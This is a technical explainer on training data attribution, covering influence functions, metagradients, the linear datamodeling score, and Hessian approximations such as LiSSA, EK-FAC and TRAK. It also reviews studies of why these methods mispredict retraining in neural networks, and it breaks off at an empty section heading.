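# Metagradients and influence functions for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples

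## Predicting how a model would behave with different training data

Training data attribution is a branch of machine-learning research that traces a trained model's behaviour to particular training examples. Researchers use it to find mislabelled or poisoned examples, to choose better training sets, and to estimate how a model would change if some of its data were removed. Many of its methods use the rate at which a model's output changes when a training example is given slightly more or less weight. Statisticians call this rate an influence function and have worked with it for decades on simple models. Machine-learning researchers call it a metagradient when they calculate it through the model's entire training process.

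### Training, and the question of removal

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training is the process that sets them. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's output falls from what a training example calls for. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. With θₜ for the parameters after t steps and η for the step size, the simplest version of the update is

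θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (sum of the loss gradients of the examples in the batch)

Training a large model involves many thousands of these updates. Each example moves the parameters from where earlier examples left them, and the final parameters contain no record of what each example contributed.

Saying that a training example "caused" an output usually means that the output would have been different without it. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask how a model's predictions would change if a single training point had been missing. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which involves deleting the example, training again from the start, and comparing the two models on the output of interest. Koh and Liang called this "prohibitively slow", although their models were tiny by present standards.

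Retraining a model without each training example in turn is just about possible for a small image dataset. The standard CIFAR-10 dataset has 50,000 training images, and Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, could train a classifier on half of them in 17 seconds on one GPU. If a full run takes twice as long, leaving out every image in turn would take that GPU about twenty days. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe an open language model with 32 billion parameters whose main pretraining mix held 3.87 billion documents. The whole training process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs and cost some $2.75 million, with 47 of those days spent on the base model. Retraining the base model once per document would take the same cluster roughly 500 million years. These estimates cover only single deletions, and a pool of n examples has 2ⁿ possible subsets.

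Searching the training data for text that resembles the output takes far less compute, but resemblance is not the same as causal influence. For example, Koh and Liang show a training image of a 7 that makes their model less confident about a test image of a 7. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents by word overlap and by estimated influence. For one language model, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, which is well above chance but far too little overlap for one ranking to replace the other. Retraining gives firmer evidence. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, deleted the 60,000 sentences with the highest estimated influence on a point of grammar, and the retrained models lost more accuracy on it than models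 retrained without 60,000 sentences chosen for shared vocabulary.

### Data weights

Attribution researchers avoid retraining by describing the training set as a vector of data weights, w. Each of the n examples has a weight wᵢ, which multiplies its loss during training. Setting every weight to 1, written w = **1**, gives ordinary training. Setting wᵢ to 0 removes example i, since its gradient then adds nothing to any update, and setting it to 0.5 halves the example's contribution to the gradient at each step where it appears.

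Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set out the notation that the rest of this subject needs. The learning algorithm A takes the weights and returns the trained parameters, A(w). Everything else about training sits inside A: the architecture, the step size, the number of steps and, in their setting, the random starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the same w always yields the same model. A measurement φ then takes the trained model and returns one number, such as its loss on a particular test example. The behaviour that φ measures is the query. Chaining the two gives

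f(w) = φ(A(w))

which goes straight from a choice of data to the value of the query. Looking up f at a new w means training a new model, and the aim of attribution is to know f(w) without doing so.

A model small enough to work by hand shows what f looks like. Suppose the model has a single parameter θ, the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on each is its squared distance from θ. Training to the lowest total loss gives the weighted average of the data:

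f(w) = (2w₁ + 4w₂ + 9w₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

where the query is simply the value of θ. With all weights at 1, θ is 5. With w₃ at 0, θ is 3, the average of 2 and 4.

Data weights make the choice to include or exclude a training example differentiable. An example is either in a training set or out of it, and a function defined only at those two points has no slope. Letting the weight take any value in between makes it possible to calculate how fast the query changes as the weight moves away from 1. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) treats data weights as one kind of metaparameter, a quantity that is fixed before training and affects the trained model, such as the learning rate. It defines the metagradient as the derivative of the model's output with respect to the metaparameters. When the metaparameters are data weights, the metagradient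 is a list of n derivatives, one per training example. It is written ∇f(**1**) when the starting point is ordinary training, where every weight is 1.

### The first-order prediction

With those derivatives in hand, one can predict the query's value for any other weighting by extending a straight line from ordinary training:

f(w) ≈ f(**1**) + ∇f(**1**) · (w − **1**)

The dot means multiplying each example's derivative by the change in its weight and adding up the results. Removing example i changes its weight by −1 and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the predicted change in the query is minus the derivative for example i. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) write the predicted change for a set of removed examples as minus the sum of their derivatives.

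When the query is a test loss, a positive derivative means that giving a training example more weight raises the loss. The example hurts that prediction, so removing it should lower the loss. A helpful example has a negative derivative, and removing it should raise the loss.

In the three-number model, the derivatives at **1** are −1 for the 2, −1/3 for the 4 and 4/3 for the 9. If the weight of the 9 is lowered to 0.9, the line gives θ = 4.87, and the true value is 4.86. If the 9 is removed altogether, the line gives 3.67, and the true value is 3. The line predicts the right direction but well under the full change, because a derivative describes a small change in weight and deletion is a large one. This shortfall shrinks as the dataset grows. For an average of n numbers, the true effect of removing one is n/(n − 1) times the predicted effect, so with 50,000 numbers the error is one part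 in 50,000. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because f may bend sharply near **1**, and the derivatives are also hard to obtain. Koh and Liang estimated them from the finished model's second derivatives; other methods work through the training run.

Summing derivatives over a removed group assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of removing the group equals the sum of the effects of removing its members separately. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK* that the great majority of attribution methods are additive, and that making a first-order prediction in the data weights is equivalent to assuming additivity. Even exact leave-one-out effects may not be additive. In the small model, removing the 9 lowers θ by 2 and removing the 2 raises it by 1.5. These effects sum to a fall of 0.5, but removing both examples lowers θ by 1, from 5 to 4.

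If two documents state the same fact and either one is enough for the model to learn it, the model loses the fact only when both are deleted. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) object to summed scores because an example's contribution can depend on which others are present, as it does here.

### Scoring predictions against retrained models

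The standard test of an attribution method grew out of a more compute-intensive way of getting the scores, which uses retraining instead of differentiation. Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained more than three million CIFAR-10 classifiers on random subsets of the images, recorded how each one did on a given test image, and fitted a linear function that predicts the result from which training images were present. On new subsets, its predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the expected outputs of the retrained models. An additive rule can therefore describe the average result of training a deep network very well, at least for random subsets of the kind used to fit it, but few groups have enough compute to find the rule this way.

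Park and colleagues used the same idea to build the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a test for methods that need less compute. For one query, it works as follows.

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the query's value.
3. Predict each of those values by adding up the method's scores.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted value and again by actual value, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation). It is 1 when the orders agree completely, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

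The method's overall LDS is the average over many queries. Park and colleagues add the scores of the training examples that are kept, while Chen and colleagues subtract the scores of those that are removed. For any one query, the two totals differ by a constant, so they give the same ranking.

In an invented example, a model trained on all the data has a loss of 0.50 on a test image. The model is then retrained five times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the data.

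| Retrained model | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.51 | 0.56 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.53 | 0.64 | 5 | 5 |

Only B and C are out of order. With m models and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6D / (m(m² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here D is 2 and m is 5, which gives 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

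An LDS of 0.9 over many subsets would mean that the method ranks random deletions in nearly the right order, from those that raise the loss most to those that lower it most. The LDS doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size, so shrinking them all tenfold would leave it at 0.9. In the table, the actual losses spread over a range of 0.25 and the predicted ones over only 0.05, which doesn't affect the score. Anyone who needs to know how much a deletion would change the loss has to compare the predicted and actual values themselves.

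A high LDS also doesn't show that any single example's score is correct. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so each prediction is a sum of 500 scores. Suppose a method assigns one photograph's influence to a near-copy of it. The prediction stays the same for any subset that drops both photographs or neither, and is off by one term in 500 for the rest. The ranking of the predictions would hardly change, but someone looking up the most influential photograph would find the wrong one. Random subsets also seldom remove all the examples that matter most to one query, though someone acting on the scores would be likely to try that deletion.

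Five models are far too few in practice, because a random ordering would score 0.9 or better one time in 24. Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) found that using few subsets biases the usual estimate, and that 32 subsets with a correction for this did as well as 96 without it. It also quantified a second bias: when the target is the average result of retraining, chance differences between training runs pull the score towards zero. By its formula, a perfect predictor of that average would score somewhat under 0.8 on a typical CIFAR-10 query with five retrainings per subset, a common choice. An LDS of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many models were used and whether their random choices were held fixed. The share of data removed matters too, because a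 linear approximation made at **1** must extrapolate much further when half the examples are removed than when 1% are.

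## Influence functions, from statistics to neural networks

In 1974 the statistician Frank Hampel published "The influence curve and its role in robust estimation", about how far a single observation can move an estimate. (Ilyas and Engstrom misprint the year as 1947.) An influence curve plots the effect on an estimate of adding a very small amount of data at any given value. For an average the curve is a straight line, so one extreme enough observation can move the average any distance. For a median the curve levels off, which is why statisticians call the median robust.

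Louis Jaeckel introduced a closely related idea, the infinitesimal jackknife, in 1972. The ordinary jackknife recalculates an estimate with each observation left out in turn, as leave-one-out retraining does with a model. Jaeckel's version avoids the recalculation by taking the derivative of the estimate with respect to each observation's weight. Over the following decade, Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg used such derivatives to find the observations that a regression depends on most. The datasets were small. Koh and Liang mention one from 1980 with 24 observations and ten parameters.

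### The classical formula

The formula follows from the fact that a smooth loss has zero gradient at its minimum. Suppose training minimises the weighted average loss

J(θ, w) = (1/n) · Σⱼ wⱼ ℓⱼ(θ)

where ℓⱼ(θ) is the loss on example j when the parameters are θ. For the weights alone to determine the trained parameters, J must have a unique minimum. With several minima, the outcome would also depend on where training started. The derivation further assumes that training reaches the minimum and doesn't stop short of it. The trained parameters θ(w) then satisfy

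(1/n) · Σⱼ wⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ(w)) = 0

This holds for every choice of weights near **1**, so the left-hand side stays at zero when wᵢ changes a little. A change in wᵢ rescales example i's own gradient. It also moves the parameters, which alters the gradient of every example. These two effects have to cancel:

(1/n) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ) + H · ∂θ/∂wᵢ = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to the parameters. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If H has an inverse, the equation gives

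∂θ/∂wᵢ = −(1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

The implicit function theorem justifies this step. It guarantees that when the losses are smooth enough and H is invertible, the zero-gradient condition really does define θ as a differentiable function of w near ordinary training. The chain rule then turns the change in the parameters into a change in the query φ:

∂f/∂wᵢ = −(1/n) · ∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

This is the classical influence function. The predicted effect of removing example i is the same expression without the minus sign. Many papers leave out the 1/n, and some reverse the sign. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the finished model, so no record of the training run is needed.

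The training gradient measures how strongly example i pulls on the parameters, and H⁻¹ converts that pull into how far they move. They move further in directions where the loss is flat, because moving that way raises the loss on the other examples less. Koh and Liang illustrated the effect of H⁻¹ with a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without H⁻¹ every training image of a 7 appears to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7. Including H⁻¹ lets the formula identify the training 7s that make the prediction worse.

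The assumptions hold when the loss is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl) and training reaches the minimum. Many simple regression models have such a loss. The loss of a large neural network typically has many equally good minima and may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and developers typically stop training before it reaches a minimum.

### A mean fitted to four numbers

The three-number model meets all these assumptions, yet the first-order prediction still underestimated the change when the 9 was removed. The classical formula shows where the error comes from. If the same model is trained on 2, 4, 6 and 12, θ is their average, 6. The gradient of the loss on the 12 is 2 × (6 − 12) = −12, the Hessian is 2, and n is 4, so the formula predicts that removing the 12 will change θ by (1/4) × (−12)/2 = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4.

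The error comes from the Hessian. Each number supplies a quarter of the curvature that holds θ in place, and the 12 takes its quarter with it when it goes. The formula still uses the curvature of all four. Koh and Liang's derivation includes the missing term until its last step. At that point the change in the parameters on removing example i is

(H − (1/n) ∇²ℓᵢ)⁻¹ · (1/n) ∇ℓᵢ

which here comes to −3/(2 − 0.5) = −2, the correct answer. They then drop the subtracted term, because its effect is negligible when the change in weight is very small. Park and colleagues give the equivalent correction for logistic regression, which divides the prediction by one minus the example's share of the curvature. In this case −1.5 divided by 3/4 is −2.

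The correction grows with the share of the data removed. If both the 6 and the 12 are removed, the formula again predicts a change of −1.5, because the 6 equals the fitted value and so adds nothing to the prediction. The true change is −3, twice the prediction, because removing both points halves the curvature.

### Koh and Liang's version for neural networks

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Koh and Liang avoided writing the matrix down. They did the difficult calculation, finding the vector s = H⁻¹∇φ, only once per query, and then took the dot product of s with the gradient of each training example.

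To find s they needed only products of H with a vector. Such a product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along that vector, and standard software can calculate it for about the cost of an ordinary gradient. Koh and Liang used these products in two ways. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving linear equations, gave accurate answers but went through the entire training set at every step. A faster method, now usually called LiSSA, starts with r = v and repeats

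r ← v + (I − H) r

where v is the vector to multiply by H⁻¹ and I is the identity matrix. Each repetition adds another term of the series v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …, which converges to H⁻¹v if the curvature in every direction lies between 0 and 1. (Rescaling the loss takes care of the upper limit.) LiSSA can estimate H from one randomly chosen example at a time. Its weakness is flat directions. Where the curvature is 0.5, the sum quickly approaches the right answer, 2. Where it is 0.01, the right answer is 100, and the first hundred terms add up to only 63.

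If the curvature is negative in some direction, the series diverges and the formula loses its justification. Koh and Liang dealt with this by damping, which replaces H with H + λI and so adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. A large enough λ makes all the curvatures positive. Damping has the same effect as penalising the parameters for moving away from their trained values. It stabilises the estimate but also changes it. With λ at 0.01, a direction with curvature 1 is almost unaffected, but in a direction with curvature 0.0001 the multiplier falls from 10,000 to 99, so the estimate largely loses any influence that acts through very flat directions.

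The predictions agreed closely with leave-one-out retraining for a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of digits. Koh and Liang then tried a small convolutional image classifier with 2,616 parameters, which hadn't converged and needed damping. Across the 100 training images with the most influence on a test image, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. They measured the actual changes by removing one image at a time and training the already trained network for another 30,000 steps. This was an easier test than retraining from scratch, because the new model started close to the old one.

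They also examined the hinge loss of a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier. This loss has a kink where its second derivative doesn't exist. The formula badly overestimated the effect of deleting training examples because the second derivative contains no information about how close an example is to the kink. When they used a smooth approximation of the loss only in the influence calculation, the correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining rose to 0.95.

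Several of Koh and Liang's applications became standard uses of attribution. In one, a model predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data included 24 children, and they removed 20 who had not returned, so three of the four who remained had returned. When the model misjudged a child in the test set, those four examples had 30 to 40 times the influence of any other training example. In another test, they flipped the labels on 10% of 4,147 training emails for a spam filter. Checking emails in order of influence found the errors sooner than checking them in order of loss. They also used influence to design attacks. An invisible change to one of 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 57% of the 591 test images they targeted, and changes to ten training images flipped all but one.

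The hospital model and the spam filter were both logistic regressions. In the attack, Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of a large network, which also amounts to logistic regression. The method's best results therefore came from models that meet its assumptions, and later comparisons with full retraining of neural networks were much less favourable.

### EK-FAC and language models

LiSSA has to run again for every query, often for thousands of steps. By 2023, the largest models anyone had used influence functions on were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues raised that to 52 billion in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They approximated the Hessian in a form they could fit once per model and then invert with little computation for any query. The approximation uses three simplifications and partly corrects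 for the third.

The first change was to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. A network's loss curves both because the loss is a curved function of the outputs and because the outputs are a curved function of the parameters. The Gauss–Newton matrix includes only the first source of curvature, treating the network as linear around its current parameters. Its curvatures are never negative, so any positive damping makes it invertible. The second source, which it discards, can contribute positive or negative curvature, and its contribution shrinks towards zero as the model comes to fit every example.

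The next step was to treat the layers as independent, which breaks the matrix into one block per layer and discards interactions between layers. The blocks are still enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), a method from 2015, approximates each block using two small matrices. A weight's gradient is the activity of its input multiplied by an error signal at its output, and each entry in the block is the average product of two such gradients. K-FAC averages the products of activities and the products of error signals separately, then multiplies the results. For the layer above, the two matrices have about a million entries each. The approximation is exact if activities and errors are independent, but it ignores any tendency for them to be large on the same examples. If the squared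 activity and the squared error are both 2 on half the examples and both 0 on the rest, the average of their product is 2 but the product of their averages is 1, so K-FAC gives half the true curvature.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) partly fixes this. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds, measures the average squared gradient along each one, and uses that as the curvature. In the example, it would recover the correct value of 2. It can't correct the directions, so it still misses any curvature that couples one direction to another. Damping then adds λ to each measured curvature. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in the layer.

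They reduced the computation further to handle language models. They calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token (a word or part of a word) separately and hold most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. For the largest models, they also divided each layer into smaller blocks. This made the inverse quick to compute, but computing a gradient for every sequence in the pretraining data would still have taken as much computation as pretraining. They therefore either limited the search to the 10,000 sequences that shared the most vocabulary with the query, or scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences for many queries at once.

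On small regression and image tasks and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and it was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both were more accurate than a plain dot product of gradients, which doesn't use the Hessian. Grosse and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the estimates with the result of adjusting the finished model to raise or lower its loss on one example, with penalties for moving far from its original parameters and outputs. They didn't compare the estimates with retraining because they considered it too expensive. They left open how well this local adjustment reflects what the model learned from the example during training.

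### TRAK

Park and colleagues introduced TRAK in the same year. It also uses the Gauss–Newton idea, but shrinks the problem by random projection instead of dividing the matrix into blocks by layer.

TRAK starts by approximating the network's output with a straight line around the trained parameters. The output in question is the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives it. With a linear output, training the classifier becomes a logistic regression in which each example's input is its gradient. Statisticians have had a good leave-one-out formula for logistic regression since 1981. The regression has as many inputs as the network has parameters, though, so TRAK multiplies every gradient by a random matrix that shortens it to a few thousand numbers. A classic theorem guarantees that this roughly preserves the dot products between gradients,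 which are what the formula depends on. For CIFAR-10 the shortened gradients had 20,000 entries. Writing g for the shortened gradient of the query and gᵢ for that of training example i, the score from one model is

gᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ gᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

where Φ is the matrix with all the training examples' shortened gradients as its rows. It has the same three parts as the classical formula: a query gradient, an inverse curvature and a training gradient. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives almost no influence to examples that the model already gets right with confidence.

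Finally, TRAK averages over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data. Two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently, and averaging removes most of that variation. TRAK also sets the smallest scores to zero on tasks with many classes.

Each step has a drawback. The straight-line approximation ignores how the gradients themselves would change if the model were trained on other data. The random projection adds noise. Park and colleagues dropped the correction for an example's share of the curvature, along with a weighting term, after finding that neither made much difference. Averaging discards what is specific to one training run, so the scores describe what the training procedure tends to produce rather than how one existing model came about.

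Averaging over many trained models is the most computationally demanding part of TRAK. With 100 independently trained CIFAR-10 models, TRAK had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.355. With 100 snapshots from only five training runs, it reached 0.329 using a small fraction of the training computation. Across the paper's experiments, TRAK matched retraining-based datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

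Park and colleagues also tested TRAK by fine-tuning a language model with about 300 million parameters on short passages that stated facts, then retraining it without the passages that TRAK ranked highest for a set of questions. This cut the model's accuracy on those questions by 34%. Removing the passages that stated the answers cut it by only 12%, possibly because the model could combine other facts or learn the form of an answer from similar sentences.

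### Do better Hessians give better predictions?

It wasn't obvious that a more accurate Hessian would bring the formula's estimates closer to the results of retraining, because the formula depends on assumptions that neural networks violate. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough for them to calculate the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 tiny images of handwritten digits and scored each approximation against 5,000 retrained models per setting, 50 for each of 100 random halves of the data.

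More accurate matrices generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix scored highest, followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix with separate layers, then EK-FAC and then K-FAC. The table breaks down the total decline in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC for an eight-layer network. The error columns show how far each step moves the approximate inverse from the true one. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

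| Simplification | Share of error: 10 epochs | 100 | 1,000 | Share of LDS loss: 10 epochs | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% | 3% | 0% | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Separating the layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% | 27% | 51% | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 58% | 41% | 18% | 24% | 39% |

A step's share of the error is a poor guide to how much it lowers LDS. After 10 epochs, the step to Gauss–Newton contributed 4% of the error but 72% of the drop in LDS. The model was still far from fitting its data, so the curvature that this step discards was large. By 1,000 epochs, separating the layers lowered LDS the most. In their abstract, Hong and colleagues attribute most of both the error and the drop in LDS to K-FAC's incorrect curvature values, which EK-FAC corrects. Their figures support this for the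 error in most settings, but those values account for less than half of the drop in LDS in every setting they tabulate.

These were very small networks without attention layers, and Hong and colleagues caution that the ordering may not hold for large models. The differences between methods also narrowed as training approached convergence.

Another way to improve the inverse is to start from EK-FAC and correct it. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with ASTRA, which runs the same kind of series as LiSSA but uses EK-FAC to rescale each step. The rescaling evens out the curvature, so flat directions no longer need thousands of terms. ASTRA was more accurate than EK-FAC alone, took fewer steps than the plain series, and gave significantly better attributions.

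Work from 2026 still uses the simpler options. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples for four open-weight language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares three Hessian approximations. The simplest replaces H with the identity matrix, which reduces the score to the similarity between two gradients. The paper cites other 2026 work as reason to think this approximation performs better than its simplicity suggests.

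Even with a perfect inverse, the formula might not describe a network that never reached a unique minimum. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) justifies the formula without requiring a convex loss. It follows the effect of one example's weight through successive training updates and proves that, as training continues, this effect approaches the value that the classical formula gives. The proof requires smooth losses, bounded parameters, and step sizes that shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. It concerns the limit of ever longer training, but real runs are finite. For example, Koh and Liang's small convolutional network had a training loss of 0.14 after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000, each using the full training set, lowered it to 0.12.

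## Why influence functions mispredict retraining in neural networks

Comparisons with retraining show that the classical formula often fails to rank even single deletions correctly by their effect on a neural network. It works much better on convex models, where it ranks deletions well but misjudges the size of their effects when many examples are removed at once.

### Groups of examples in convex models

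Removing a group of examples also removes the group's contribution to the curvature of the loss, as the four-number example showed. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured how much this matters on real data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing many groups whose members would have similar effects on the model, such as examples that shared a feature or that all had a large estimated influence on the same test point.

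Koh and colleagues retrained models without each group of training examples and found rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between the predicted and actual effects. The predicted sizes were much less accurate. They were usually too small, but for groups whose removal should have lowered the test loss, they could be too small or too large. Recalculating the curvature without the group brought most predictions close to the actual effects, but this requires a separate matrix inverse for every group. Koh and colleagues also showed that such high correlations aren't guaranteed, even for convex models, and they could only partly explain why real datasets produced them.

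On this evidence, a developer with a logistic regression model could use influence functions to find which data source matters most, but would probably underestimate the damage from dropping it.

### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the formula on neural networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a dataset of four measurements for each of 150 flowers. These networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so errors in approximating its inverse couldn't explain a poor result. To measure a flower's true effect, they removed it from the training data, trained the finished network for another 7,500 steps, and recorded the change in loss on one test flower.

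The results depended heavily on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds equal curvature in every direction, making the loss more like a bowl. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, training without weight decay lowered the rank correlation from 0.97 to 0.51. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

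They then tested image classifiers. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, calculated over the 40 training images estimated to influence it most. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits. The networks are listed roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
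| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Deeper networks generally did worse. Weight decay didn't always help, and on CIFAR-10, VGG13 and ResNet18 had higher correlations without it. The correlation also depended on which images were used. For the small convolutional network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it fell sharply when Basu and colleagues replaced the most influential training images with images from the 30th percentile of the scores. Koh and Liang's good result for a similar network came from the 100 most influential images, whose effects seem to be the easiest to predict.

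On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. A control run raised doubts about the measurement itself. Training the finished network for two more epochs with nothing removed lowered its loss on one of the test images by 0.679. Two extra epochs with one training image removed would therefore have changed the loss considerably even if that image had no influence.

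### Disputes over the test protocol

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width. They suggested that the trend Basu and colleagues had found might have come from too few repetitions, since the earlier paper reported no statistical tests.

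They also objected to rank correlation as a measure. Two of their examples had a rank correlation of about 0.85, although the predicted effects followed the true ones closely, apart from scale, in one and deviated widely in the other. Their third objection was to continuing training from the trained parameters. On Iris the test loss settled smoothly after a deletion, but on MNIST it fluctuated, which suggested that the network had left the minimum where it started. Basu and colleagues had compared this method with retraining from scratch and found similar correlations.

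Epifano and colleagues concluded that, because these tests were flawed, there was no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. Their own results make that hard to accept in full, since only the smallest of the networks they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had a significant correlation. Their reply weakens the claim that depth and width cause the failures, but it doesn't show that the formula works on larger networks.

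Retraining can also give different answers from one run to the next. Karthikeyan K and Anders Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, recalculated influence scores for 200 test examples after changing only the random starting parameters, only the order of the data or only the batch size. The scores changed greatly each time, and leave-one-out effects were among the least stable. Some researchers see this variation as noise that averaging over runs can remove, so it doesn't by itself make leave-one-out tests wrong.

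### Five sources of the gap

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the mismatch into parts to explain it. They built a chain of procedures that starts with retraining from scratch and ends with the formula's estimate. Each step changes one thing, and the distance between the models before and after it measures how much that change contributes to the mismatch.

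1. **Warm start.** Retraining begins from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones. This matters when the loss has many minima, because training tends to end in one near its starting point.
2. **Proximity.** The loss gains a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. Damping adds the same penalty to the formula.
3. **Non-convergence.** A new loss, for which the trained parameters are already optimal, replaces the original training loss. Without this change, a network that stopped early would go on improving on all its data, and that improvement would look like an effect of the deletion.
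4. **Linearisation.** Straight-line approximations replace the network's outputs, and a quadratic replaces the loss.
5. **Approximate solving.** LiSSA estimates the solution to the resulting equations, in place of an exact answer.

They deleted 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and kept the data in the same order when retraining from scratch. The table gives the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data at each step. Output scales differ between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

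| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Network with two hidden layers, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Eight-layer autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
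| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Logistic regression showed no measurable gap, as expected of a convex model trained to its minimum. In the neural networks, warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for nearly all of the gap. Their combined share was about 95% even for the transformer, where the linearisation and solver errors were largest. A better linear solver would therefore do little to bring the formula closer to retraining, at least for single deletions. The linearisation error rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the data.

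Training for longer reduced the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduced every part of the mismatch, which fits the Iris results. More damping made the equations easier to solve and reduced the linearisation error, but it also widened the proximity gap. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, and depth made no clear difference.

In the earlier experiments, Basu and colleagues continued training from the finished parameters, so their main comparisons leave out the warm-start gap. The comparisons still include the effect of extra training, which they measured directly in an ImageNet control run.

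### The proximal Bregman response function

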